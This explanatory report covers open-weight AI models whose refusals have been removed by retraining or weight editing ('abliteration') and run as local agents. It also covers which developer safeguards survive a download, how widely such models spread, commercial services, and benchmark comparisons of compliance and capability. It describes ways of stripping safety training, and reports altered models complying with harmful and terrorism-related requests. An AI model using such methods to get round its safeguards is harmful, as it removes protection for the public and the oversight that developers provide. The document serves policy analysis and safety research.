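# Open-weight AI models with refusals removed, used as local agents

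## What a local agent without refusals is

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once someone has downloaded them, the company that made the model cannot take that copy back. People can use a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only through a provider's app or programming interface. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but this is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment commissioned by the British government, points out that most developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

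Companies generally train both kinds of model to refuse requests that look harmful. Someone who has a copy of an open-weight model can remove the refusals, run the altered model on their own hardware and connect it to tools that read files, search the web or run programs. The result is a local agent without refusals. No company can turn down the user's requests, watch the session or close the account. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the head of an AI security company lists cybersecurity research among the legitimate uses of such models, and a terrorism researcher says police may want to simulate possible attacks. The same report describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model.

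### One request, step by step

A local agent has four parts. The open-weight model is a large file on the user's disk. A local runner, such as Ollama or llama.cpp, loads that file into memory and passes text through it. The agent harness is the program that offers the model tools, carries out its calls and keeps the records. The tools are small functions. If a user asks the agent to sort a folder of three hundred files into subfolders by type, the model calls one tool to list the files, another to make each subfolder and a third to move each file.

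The harness sends the runner the request and a description of each tool. The model first outputs a structured call with the names of the listing tool and the folder. Nothing has happened on the disk yet. A model can only request a tool call and needs a harness to execute it, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of models. The harness runs the listing tool and adds three hundred file names to the conversation. Because the model has no memory between calls, the harness sends the whole conversation again, and the model outputs a call to make a folder for invoices. The harness makes the folder and reports the result, and the next call moves a file into it.

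*Tool calling*, part of Ollama's documentation, gives a short program for an agent loop, with addition and multiplication as the tools. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no tool call, and the user reads that reply as the closing message.

This kind of setup is ordinary. IBM's tutorial *Tool Calling with Ollama* shows how to build a program similar to the file sorter. A model on the user's machine calls tools that search a folder for a keyword, and a second local model describes the photos so that the search includes them.

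Definitions of "harness" vary. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word for all the software and configuration that lets a model receive context, use tools, track its state and resume work. Hugging Face prefers to separate the running loop from the instructions and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that in many products "harness" means everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful here.

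The harness and the model need not sit in the same place. A coding agent on a laptop may send every turn to a hosted model, and then the provider can see every turn. Other harnesses accept any model the user plugs in. In a local agent the model is self-hosted as well, meaning that it runs on hardware the user owns or rents, anything from a laptop to a server cluster. (The hardware limits how large a model the user can run, and so how good an agent.)

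When a model with its refusals intact gets a harmful request, it outputs text declining to help instead of a tool call. The harness has no call to carry out, so the loop ends. A refusal-removed model is an open-weight model that someone has altered after release so that it rarely or never refuses. Given the same request, it outputs the tool call, and the harness carries it out like any other. The runner, the harness and the tools are the same in both cases.

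### What a company can restrict, and what survives a download

A first-party restriction is a limit that the company behind a model places on its use. Publishing the model's weights affects the six main ones very differently.

| Restriction | Hosted model | Downloaded, unaltered | Downloaded, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Apply | Apply | Gone |
| Input and output filters | Apply | Only if the user runs them | Only if the user runs them |
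| Monitoring | Applies | Gone | Gone |
| Account bans | Apply | Gone | Gone |
| Vetted access | Applies | Gone | Gone |
| Withdrawal of the model | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they are included when someone downloads it. OpenAI uses them as one of several layers of protection, alongside classifiers around the model, offline detection of abuse and disruption of the people responsible. Even refusals can depend on the provider. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more conservatively when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. This training would do little in a downloaded model, since nobody would be flagging users.

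Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. For example, when the classifiers in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system sends it to a weaker model, The Hacker News (2026) reported at the June launch. Developers can also publish filters alongside open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers this worthwhile but notes that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filters off.

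A model's developer can monitor use and ban accounts only if requests pass through its servers. When people run the model on their own or rented hardware, the developer cannot see a pattern of abuse, trace it to a person or shut that person out. A cloud firm that rents out the hardware might still drop a customer under its own rules.

Vetted access means that only approved users get the model, or get it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the US government and companies in OpenAI's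 trusted-access program got access to Astra first. An open-weight developer can also limit access to selected testers before publication, but this vetting offers no protection once the weights are published.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model as it can a hosted one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Sites that host models can take copies down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Takedowns do not stop a motivated person who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere.

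So downloading a model removes nearly everything on the list, even with its parameters unchanged. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". The admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Removing the refusals as well leaves only the restrictions the user chooses to keep.

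### Three things people call "uncensored"

The label "uncensored" covers at least three kinds of model, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to the others.

A retrained model has gone through further training on data that contains no refusals. The Dolphin models are the best-known family of this kind. An edited model, usually labeled "abliterated", has had its weights changed directly, without further training. On Hugging Face, edited models now outnumber those that had their guardrails removed in other ways, according to a research consortium's count cited by WYSU. Either method can suppress refusal because it is a shallow, separable part of what the model learned, and most of the model's knowledge and skill remains.

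A permissive model is an unaltered release that refuses little. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the open-weight model and tested its safeguards in two ways. CAISI asked it 30 single questions about hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI also ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for known software flaws, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused.

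GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but did not refuse technical work when the wording was neutral, so neither "censored" nor "uncensored" describes it accurately. This is quite a large gap for an agent, since a person who wants an exploit doesn't need to state a bad motive. CAISI did not test altered versions of the model, so its results don't show whether removing refusals damages a model. It presents its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

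Two similar cases are easy to confuse with models whose refusals were deliberately removed. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering. It doesn't change the weights, and it can fail or make the answers worse. CAISI found that public jailbreaks often reduced the useful detail in GLM-5.2's answers. Refusals also sometimes weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on common, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

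Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's refusals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they don't need to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can remove the refusals and publish the resulting model for ordinary users to download.

### Disposition and capability

Removing refusals changes what a model will do when asked (its disposition), but there is no reason to expect it to add to what the model can do (its capability).

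A model's willingness to carry out a request is separate from its ability to do so. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from the same company, share one underlying model but have different restrictions. GLM-5.2 never refused, but it was considerably less able than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI scored models by the share of exploitation milestones they reached. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, both tested with the filters around them turned off.

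In practice, a model's refusals and its capability are not perfectly separate. An agent that refuses a task scores zero on it, even if it could have done it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a skilled, well-funded group could get out of it. They cite evidence that removing refusals exposes more dangerous capability in larger models, which makes sense because a weak model has little for refusals to hide. Removing refusals may also make the model less competent, and only testing the altered version can show by how much.

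Developers can limit a model's capabilities directly by leaving hazardous material out of its training data, so that prompting cannot make it recall that material. Casper and colleagues report that this works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or behaviors such as refusal, and that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. An agent with a search tool can also look up what its training left out, and Tse and colleagues concede that filtering the training data does not stop it from using what it finds.

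### Uplift and protective value

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could achieve by other available means. If a search engine and a textbook would have done as well, the uplift is zero, however alarming the model's answer looks. The other means include other models, so each open release becomes part of the baseline against which people judge the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

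Protective value is the harm that a restriction prevents or delays, given the alternatives its targets have. Let *b* be an attacker's chance of success with no AI model, *o* the chance with the best refusal-removed model the attacker can run, and *h* the chance with the best hosted model if it had no restrictions. If the restrictions on the hosted model work perfectly, the attacker will use the better of the two remaining options, so the restrictions lower the chance of success by *h* − max(*o*, *b*). This is less than *h* − *b* whenever *o* is greater than *b*.

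With invented values of *b* = 10%, *o* = 30% and *h* = 50%, the restrictions appear to make a difference of 40 percentage points (*h* − *b*) but actually make a difference of 20 (*h* − *o*). That difference would fall to zero if open-weight models caught up completely, and would be the full 40 points if the refusal-removed model were no better than a search engine. Real restrictions also sometimes fail, which lowers the figure, and real attackers may not have the hardware or patience to run the best open model, which raises it.

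The capability lag is the time between a hosted model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months for recent models. Restricting a hosted model can be worthwhile even if the restriction is certain to become pointless in half a year, as long as defenders use that time to fix the vulnerabilities the model found.

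The size of *o* and how far *h* stays ahead of it therefore matter most. How competent are self-hosted agents without refusals at long tasks, on the hardware people actually have? When anyone can get such agents, what harm do the companies' restrictions still prevent or delay?

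## The Dolphin models and the spread of models without refusals

The best-known models with refusals removed began as a project by Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI*. In 2023 he started publishing "uncensored" versions of other people's open-weight models. He first altered WizardLM and Vicuna, two chat models of the time, and the Dolphin series followed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant, not an investment, and did not disclose the amount.

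Hartford explained in *Uncensored Models* that developers had taught small open models to chat by training them on answers collected from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the models learned when to refuse and how to word a refusal. Hartford removed the refusals, and the answers he considered biased, from the training data and trained the models again.

### Hartford's case for removing refusals

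Hartford thought it plainly good that a public chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb. He objected to refusals in models that people run themselves, and he gave four arguments.

One of Hartford's arguments was cultural and political. He argued that ChatGPT's refusals reflected American popular culture and law, with a liberal slant, and saw no reason why everyone else's models should inherit them. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote. This is a good argument about politics and taste, but it is much weaker when applied to the requests that worry governments. Hardly anyone thinks that help with a bomb is a matter of cultural preference, and Hartford doesn't seem to either.

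He also argued that refusals obstruct legitimate uses, such as writing a convincing murderer for a novel or erotic roleplay for adults. Some people are just curious, and he is right that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. But a model without refusals gives the same answer to someone who is curious and someone who intends to build a bomb.

Hartford's main argument for the later Dolphin releases is that he owns his computer, so the software on it should do what he wants, as his toaster, car and lighter do. This comparison leaves out uplift: a capable model, unlike a lighter, can supply skill that its owner lacks. How much this matters depends on how capable the model is, and the models of 2023 were not very capable.

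Finally, anyone who wants to add their own rules to a model needs one without somebody else's rules underneath. Hartford called this "composable alignment".

Hartford then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to rebut the essay, and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to uncensored models*. Its main objection is that he had not dealt with the risk of misuse. Hartford allowed that both sides had some validity, but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

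### From chatbot to agent

The first Dolphin models were based on Llama and Mistral. Versions of Mixtral, Yi, Phi and Qwen came later, according to LLMReference's *Dolphin Models by Cognitive Computations*. Each release takes a model that a larger company paid to train and changes how it responds, so Dolphin's abilities have always depended on what Meta, Mistral or Alibaba published.

By early 2025 the series was aimed at agents as well as chat. The model page from Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, advertises a "general purpose local model" for coding, math, function calling (also known as tool calling) and agentic use. The training data included a public collection of function-calling examples, which gives the claim some support.

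The sales pitch had also changed to focus more on business than on culture. According to the page, companies behind hosted models control the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), change or retire versions, impose one set of values on every application and can see every query. Dolphin is presented as giving the owner control over all of this.

Only one of those four complaints is about refusals. Privacy and stability are good reasons to self-host a model but not to remove its refusals, because an unaltered open-weight model on the same computer would keep queries just as private and would never change without notice.

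Hartford's group now uses the name Quixi AI, and its list of core values includes "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations". Dolphin has moved to a separate account, which has published a line of models called X1. *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025), a catalog entry from the hosting company Featherless, gives a date of October 14, 2025 for the 8-billion-parameter version and lists tool calling as supported. The Dolphin project has also altered a 405-billion-parameter model using eight Nvidia chips, one server's worth. The newest release appears to be X1 Trinity Nano, though its date is unclear. *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano GGUF*, the page for a copy uploaded by Iambackup, includes instructions for several local runners and an agent harness, enough to set up a complete local agent.

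Dolphin is still not a strong agent by current standards. The 8-billion-parameter X1 is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Dolphin 3.0, built on the same base, scored 10.5% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 22.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. By comparison, the 2026 open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's latest survey. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the best hosted one on a general index in September. Because the tests differ, they don't show exactly how far Dolphin trails, but the gap is clearly large.

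Dolphin matters mostly as a precedent. It showed that people wanted models without refusals, and others now remove refusals from much better models.

### Counting the models

In 2024 a research team removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. In 2026 the head of the AI security company Alice told WYSU that this kind of work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

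Counts of models on Hugging Face show how the practice grew. Journalists have reported how many carry particular labels, most recently Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. For a more thorough count, Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected every language model on the site whose name, tags or description matched any of eighteen terms.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
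|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models labeled "abliterated" | WYSU |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Language models matching any of eighteen terms, from "uncensored" to "roleplay" | Sokhansanj |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models labeled "abliterated" | WYSU |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models labeled "abliterated", "uncensored" or similar | Stokel-Walker |

The two rows that use the same label show roughly tenfold growth in about two years. The drop in the column after September 2025 isn't evidence of a decline, because Sokhansanj counted a much broader set of models, including models tagged for roleplay, which may still have their refusals.

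The counts also overstate the variety of models, because many entries are the same altered model in another file format or at another level of compression. The most active account in Sokhansanj's data hosted 1,593 of the 8,608 entries, and it seems to belong to one person who converts models in bulk. New entries tended to arrive in waves after each major open-weight release, which suggests that people had a routine ready to apply to new models.

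These models are rare on Hugging Face. The site had 2.96 million public models at the end of July 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on an earlier Hugging Face survey. Stokel-Walker's count of 6,500 is about one in 450 of that total.

Downloads follow a similar pattern. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million for the whole collection, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. By comparison, a single ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, had 38.4 million.

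Of the 1,303 publisher accounts in the data, the top five had 60.6% of the downloads and the top twenty had 85.8%. Most appear to be individuals or small teams. (The paper's abstract says "top 5%" instead of top five, which looks like a slip.)

Closing the twenty accounts that supply most of these models would not stop anyone with a copy from uploading it again, and downloads would probably collect around new names. This degree of concentration is normal for Hugging Face, where 1.5% of all models receive 99.2% of all downloads, because people download from names they know.

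Models labeled "uncensored" comply with most unsafe requests, but not all. The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compares 20 altered models with 5 unaltered ones on a set of unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The test counted garbled replies as refusals, so the altered models may have refused less than a fifth of the requests. The compliance rate also doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

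### What local runners changed

Running an early open-weight model usually required some Python skill and a graphics card with enough memory to hold the whole model, and few people had both.

llama.cpp removed much of the hardware problem. It can divide a model between the graphics card's memory and the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but lets people run models that would not fit on the card. It reads a file format called GGUF, which packages the weights for home computers. It also works well with quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Some accuracy goes with the bits, though usually not enough to spoil the model for everyday purposes.

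Ollama also reduced the technical skill needed to run a model. The user types one command, and Ollama downloads the model and starts a conversation. Dolphin 3.0's page provides such a command for readers to copy.

Refusal-removed models suit this equipment well. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, which fits a mid-range gaming card, and 53.5% of the entries contained GGUF files. Current flagship models can be far too large for such hardware. The largest open-weight release from a Chinese lab in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters and would need well over a terabyte even at 4 bits per weight.

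People mostly download small models, although security officials tend to have the largest ones in mind when they talk about what refusal-removed models can do. Across Hugging Face as a whole, models above 100 billion parameters account for about 1% of downloads among models of known size. The attacker's chance of success with the best refusal-removed model they can run (*o*) depends heavily on whether they have a gaming computer or a rented server.

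Running a model at home is no longer just a hobby for specialists. In October 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie unveiled Ajax, an "uncensored" model for home computers (Downing, 2026, *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*). He says OpenAI banned him twice during its development for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Hartford's first models got their abilities from ChatGPT's answers in much the same way, but this time the provider noticed and closed the account, and the model still came out.

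### Estimating use when nothing reports back

A local agent sends its maker no record of what it does, so every estimate of use is indirect.

Download counts can overstate or understate how widely a model has spread. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user. One person who starts a new cloud server every morning can generate hundreds of downloads, while an office that downloads a file once and copies it to fifty laptops generates only one. Some accounts hide their download counts. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the model.

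Hugging Face download figures miss a large share of home use, because many home users get their models from Ollama's own library. Sokhansanj's data cover only Hugging Face. Compressed versions made up 47.5% of the entries there but only 10.1% of the tracked downloads, which doesn't establish that few people run these models on ordinary computers. All the GGUF models in the collection combined had 2.76 million downloads, while Ollama lists 3.5 million for Dolphin 3.0 alone, 852,000 for an older Dolphin based on Phi and 775,000 for one based on Mixtral. The dates of the two sets of figures don't match exactly.

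Another approach is to scan the internet for model servers whose owners have left them open to anyone. A scan can reveal which models a server holds and whether they accept tool calls. But it finds only servers whose owners were careless, so it misses models on laptops behind home routers and those run by careful criminals.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identifies the difficulty of finding such models at scale as the biggest barrier to research on them. WYSU's report mentions people on X who say they used altered models to make pornography, and a cybercrime forum where someone who wanted help with scam calls was recommended a tool for removing refusals. These cases show that such uses exist, but not how common they are, and ordinary uses such as editing a novel don't get news coverage.

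### What the models are good for

Hartford's point about fiction still holds. When a model refuses to write a torture scene, the writer loses something and nobody is any safer. The same is true when it refuses consenting adults who want erotic roleplay. Such roleplay seems to account for a good part of the demand for models without refusals, judging by the number of models tagged for it.

The case for models without refusals is stronger in security work, where refusals can leave people less safe. Defenders have to reproduce attacks to stop them, and a request to test an exploit looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. On its page *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, the startup Abliteration complains that refusals break automated tests halfway through and make the results inconsistent. The company sells a remedy, so it has a commercial interest in making this complaint.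 But Hugging Face's defenders turned to a self-hosted model after AI agents hacked the platform in 2026, which suggests the need is real.

Content moderation teams have a similar problem. To train a filter for threats or scam messages, they need thousands of examples, and a model that refuses to write such messages can't supply them.

Another argument concerns power. The developer of one removal tool told WYSU that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". This may be overblown, but vetted access does create two classes of user.

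None of these uses needs a model that never refuses. A novelist and a penetration tester need different permissions, and neither needs help with a pathogen. Removing all refusals is popular because it is easier than removing only the ones that get in the way of a particular use.

### Refusal-removed models for rent

Until late 2025, hardly any providers sold access to these models. In October of that year, Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, and found one uncensored model among 529. According to OpenRouter's *Dolphin3.0 Mistral 24B* (2025), no provider has served that Dolphin model since October 31, 2025.

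A year later, companies were selling access to uncensored models. Featherless reports 781 of them in its own catalog in *Best uncensored AI models 2026* (2026). AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers altered versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model from several competing providers, and switches customers to another provider if one fails.

Abliteration, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, is the company that drew the most attention. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported that it launched an altered version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, a few weeks after Z.ai released the original. Customers can use it through a web browser or a programming interface, at an advertised price of about $5 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A co-founder justified the service by saying that defenders need to imitate attackers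 and "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

In October the company added a cheaper model, days after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, called this the worst possible time for the release. Wright also recalled a TechCrunch test in which the company's AI proved willing, though not necessarily able, to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

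A rented model is not a local agent. Renting lets someone with a cheap laptop use a model far too large to run on it, but it also puts a company back between the user and the model. The company Abliteration says that it does not store prompts or answers by default, but they still pass through its machines, and it could refuse a customer or receive a court order. Its models also will not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese report.

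According to the same report, no US federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, and the Trump administration's voluntary framework for checking new models before release, introduced in August, excludes open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was appalled that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

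### Hugging Face's policy

Hugging Face, which hosts the files, is in practice the closest thing to a regulator. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but does not treat the removal of refusals as proof of such a design. This distinction makes sense in theory, since a novelist and a hacker may use the same model.

Hugging Face's enforcement is harder to understand. In early October 2026 it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had another altered version on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other publishers' models also remained, including one whose makers boasted that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one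 and not the others.

If the platform judges a model's design by its label, a publisher can easily evade a rule about design by deleting two words from the model's name, without changing what the model can do. The platform could test models instead, but it would have to test thousands, and a model that writes good exploits for a defender will write them for anyone.

Takedowns may still be useful. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone finished models. The difference is the effort of removing the safeguards, which is shrinking. The developer who spoke to WYSU is already working to keep his tool available in case the platforms start taking down altered models.

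## Modified and original models compared on the same tests

The thousands of refusal-removed models on Hugging Face matter only if they give people something the originals do not, which can be tested by asking both the same questions. The originals already comply with many dangerous requests, so removing refusals increases compliance less than the word "uncensored" suggests. Most modified models keep nearly all of their skill, though a few lose a lot of it.

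### Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Four were hosted and 23 were open-weight, ranging from 7 billion parameters to large flagships, and their developers came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the 23 were refusal-removed models that third parties had made and published.

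The organization has listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of them. Each request had three versions with the same technical content, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, stated no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Each test consisted of one question and one answer.

The two refusal-removed models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts, each gave about 90 responses, so the less compliant one refused about ten. The altered models that Sokhansanj tested also still refused some requests.

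Across the whole sample, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A test that only checked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count those answers as safe.

The stated reason made a large difference. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted a harmful purpose and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Developers train models to help real researchers and refuse attackers, but the model usually has only the user's word to tell them apart. (Both figures include the two refusal-removed models. Without them, each would be about five points lower.)

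Removing refusals makes a large difference for a user who announces a plan to hurt people, because the original models help with such requests only about one time in ten. The gain is much smaller if the user is willing to lie and claim to be a researcher, since the originals already help self-described researchers nearly two times in five.

### How much of the problem predates removal

Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of all responses would help someone build a weapon or prepare to kill many people, beyond what a search engine would provide. The refusal-removed models cannot account for this, because they were only two of the 27 models and supplied about 7% of the responses. Even if all their answers were useful to an attacker, at least a quarter of the answers from the other 25 models were too. Leaving the two out would raise the share of full refusals only from 57% to about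 61%.

The most serious results concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer in this area that went beyond what public sources offered, and nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. Only two of the 27 models had their refusals removed, so at least 13 of the fifteen and seven of the nine were unmodified.

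A single bad answer out of roughly ninety is enough to place a model among the fifteen, so the figure measures how many models failed at least once, not how often they failed. Still, one failure in ninety is not very reassuring for a model that anyone can question thousands of times.

Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but they complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection), agentic planning and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained models hardest to refuse the requests they expected. Removing refusals can therefore increase compliance a lot on explosives, but by at most about a third of all requests on planning and evasion, which are closer to the work someone would give an agent.

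Hosted models did not do consistently better than open-weight ones either. Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude were the safest in the pilot, with China's MiniMax close behind. But Falcon3's good result applies only to unaltered copies, and people gain more from removing a model's refusal training when that training works well.

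### Comparing the answers with a web search

Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with public sources to see whether they went beyond them. For each prompt, an AI agent ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

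This is clearly better than tests that count every answer as a success for the attacker, but it has three weaknesses as a measure of uplift.

One limitation is that the tests are timed, while someone planning an attack may have months and could find things that a search agent does not find within that limit. Part of the measured uplift is therefore time saved, which helps an attacker, but less than knowledge they could never have found themselves.

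The comparison with a web search also leaves out other models. If an unaltered open-weight model gives the same answer to anyone who claims to be a researcher, a refusal-removed model adds little, even if its answer goes far beyond what a web search finds. The effect of removing refusals should be measured against the original model, using the prompt framing that makes it refuse least.

Finally, graders judged the answers, but nobody tried to act on them. An accurate answer may still be useless to a reader who lacks the materials or practical skill, so the pilot's results are not enough to estimate an attacker's chance of success.

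Tech Against Terrorism argues that even if the information is already online, the real danger may come from a long conversation rather than a single disclosure. Over many turns, the model could correct the user's misunderstandings, refine their ideas and keep encouraging them. This is plausible, especially for a model that never refuses, but the pilot provides no evidence for it because every conversation ended after one answer.

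### What a single question leaves out

The pilot used text only, with no follow-up questions, jailbreaks, second attempts after a refusal or tools. Tech Against Terrorism therefore treats all its figures as lower bounds.

The figures seem to be a lower bound on how willing models are, since a real user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. It is less clear that they are a lower bound on danger. An agent has to carry out every step, notice what went wrong and try again, so a model that can describe how to do something in one good answer could still do badly as an agent.

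Chat tests can also mislead about whether a model will refuse harmful tasks as an agent. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) reported that the unmodified model completed 18 of 28 simulated harmful tasks as an agent, although it refused all 28 in chat. After modification, it refused none and failed only two. CAISI found a similar gap between questions and agent tasks in GLM-5.2.

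If a model's refusals are already weak when it runs as an agent, removing them changes its behavior less than you would expect from a chat benchmark. The agent's ability to complete a task then matters more than whether it would refuse.

### The cost in ordinary test scores

Several researchers have run the same standard tests on original and altered models. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) altered three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three ways each and tested them on academic knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) made 42 altered versions of ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and ran five tests on them: one of knowledge and reasoning, one of mathematics, one of following instructions and two of coding.

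There is much less evidence on tool use. Lermen and colleagues gave their Llama agents 24 harmless tasks, such as checking a fact online, finding a code in a folder of files or emailing a charity to ask where to send a donation.

| Test | Altered models | Change from the original | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge | 9 versions of three models | −1.6 to 0.0 points | Young, 2025 |
| Common sense | The same 9 | −1.5 to +0.2 points | Young, 2025 |
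| School mathematics | The same 9 | −18.8 to +1.5 points | Young, 2025 |
| Average of five tests | 42 versions of ten models | −4.2 to +0.9 points | Young, 2026 |
| Average of the same five | 4 low-refusal versions that other people had published | Within 1 point | Young, 2026 |
| Harmless tool-use tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | From 22 to 19 of 24 | Lermen and colleagues |
| Harmless tool-use tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | From 21 to 19 of 24 | Lermen and colleagues |

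Most of these changes are too small to show a real difference. In the 2026 tests, chance alone could explain a difference of one or two points on a single test. The drop in tool use looks larger, but it amounts to five tasks out of 48 across the two models, and Lermen and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. Removing refusals may have lowered tool-use scores by about ten points or not at all. This uncertainty matters because agents depend on tool use.

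A skeptic might suspect that the losses are small because the job was only half done. There is something to this. By the count of an automatic judge, the 42 versions still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 80.2% for the originals. But eight versions that other people had published refused only 6.4% on average. Four of those eight refused less than Young's best version of the same original, in one case only 0.7% of prompts, and the average scores of these four stayed within a point of the originals. Nearly complete removal can therefore cost almost nothing on these tests. (It doesn't always, and people have little reason to publish the versions that came out badly.)

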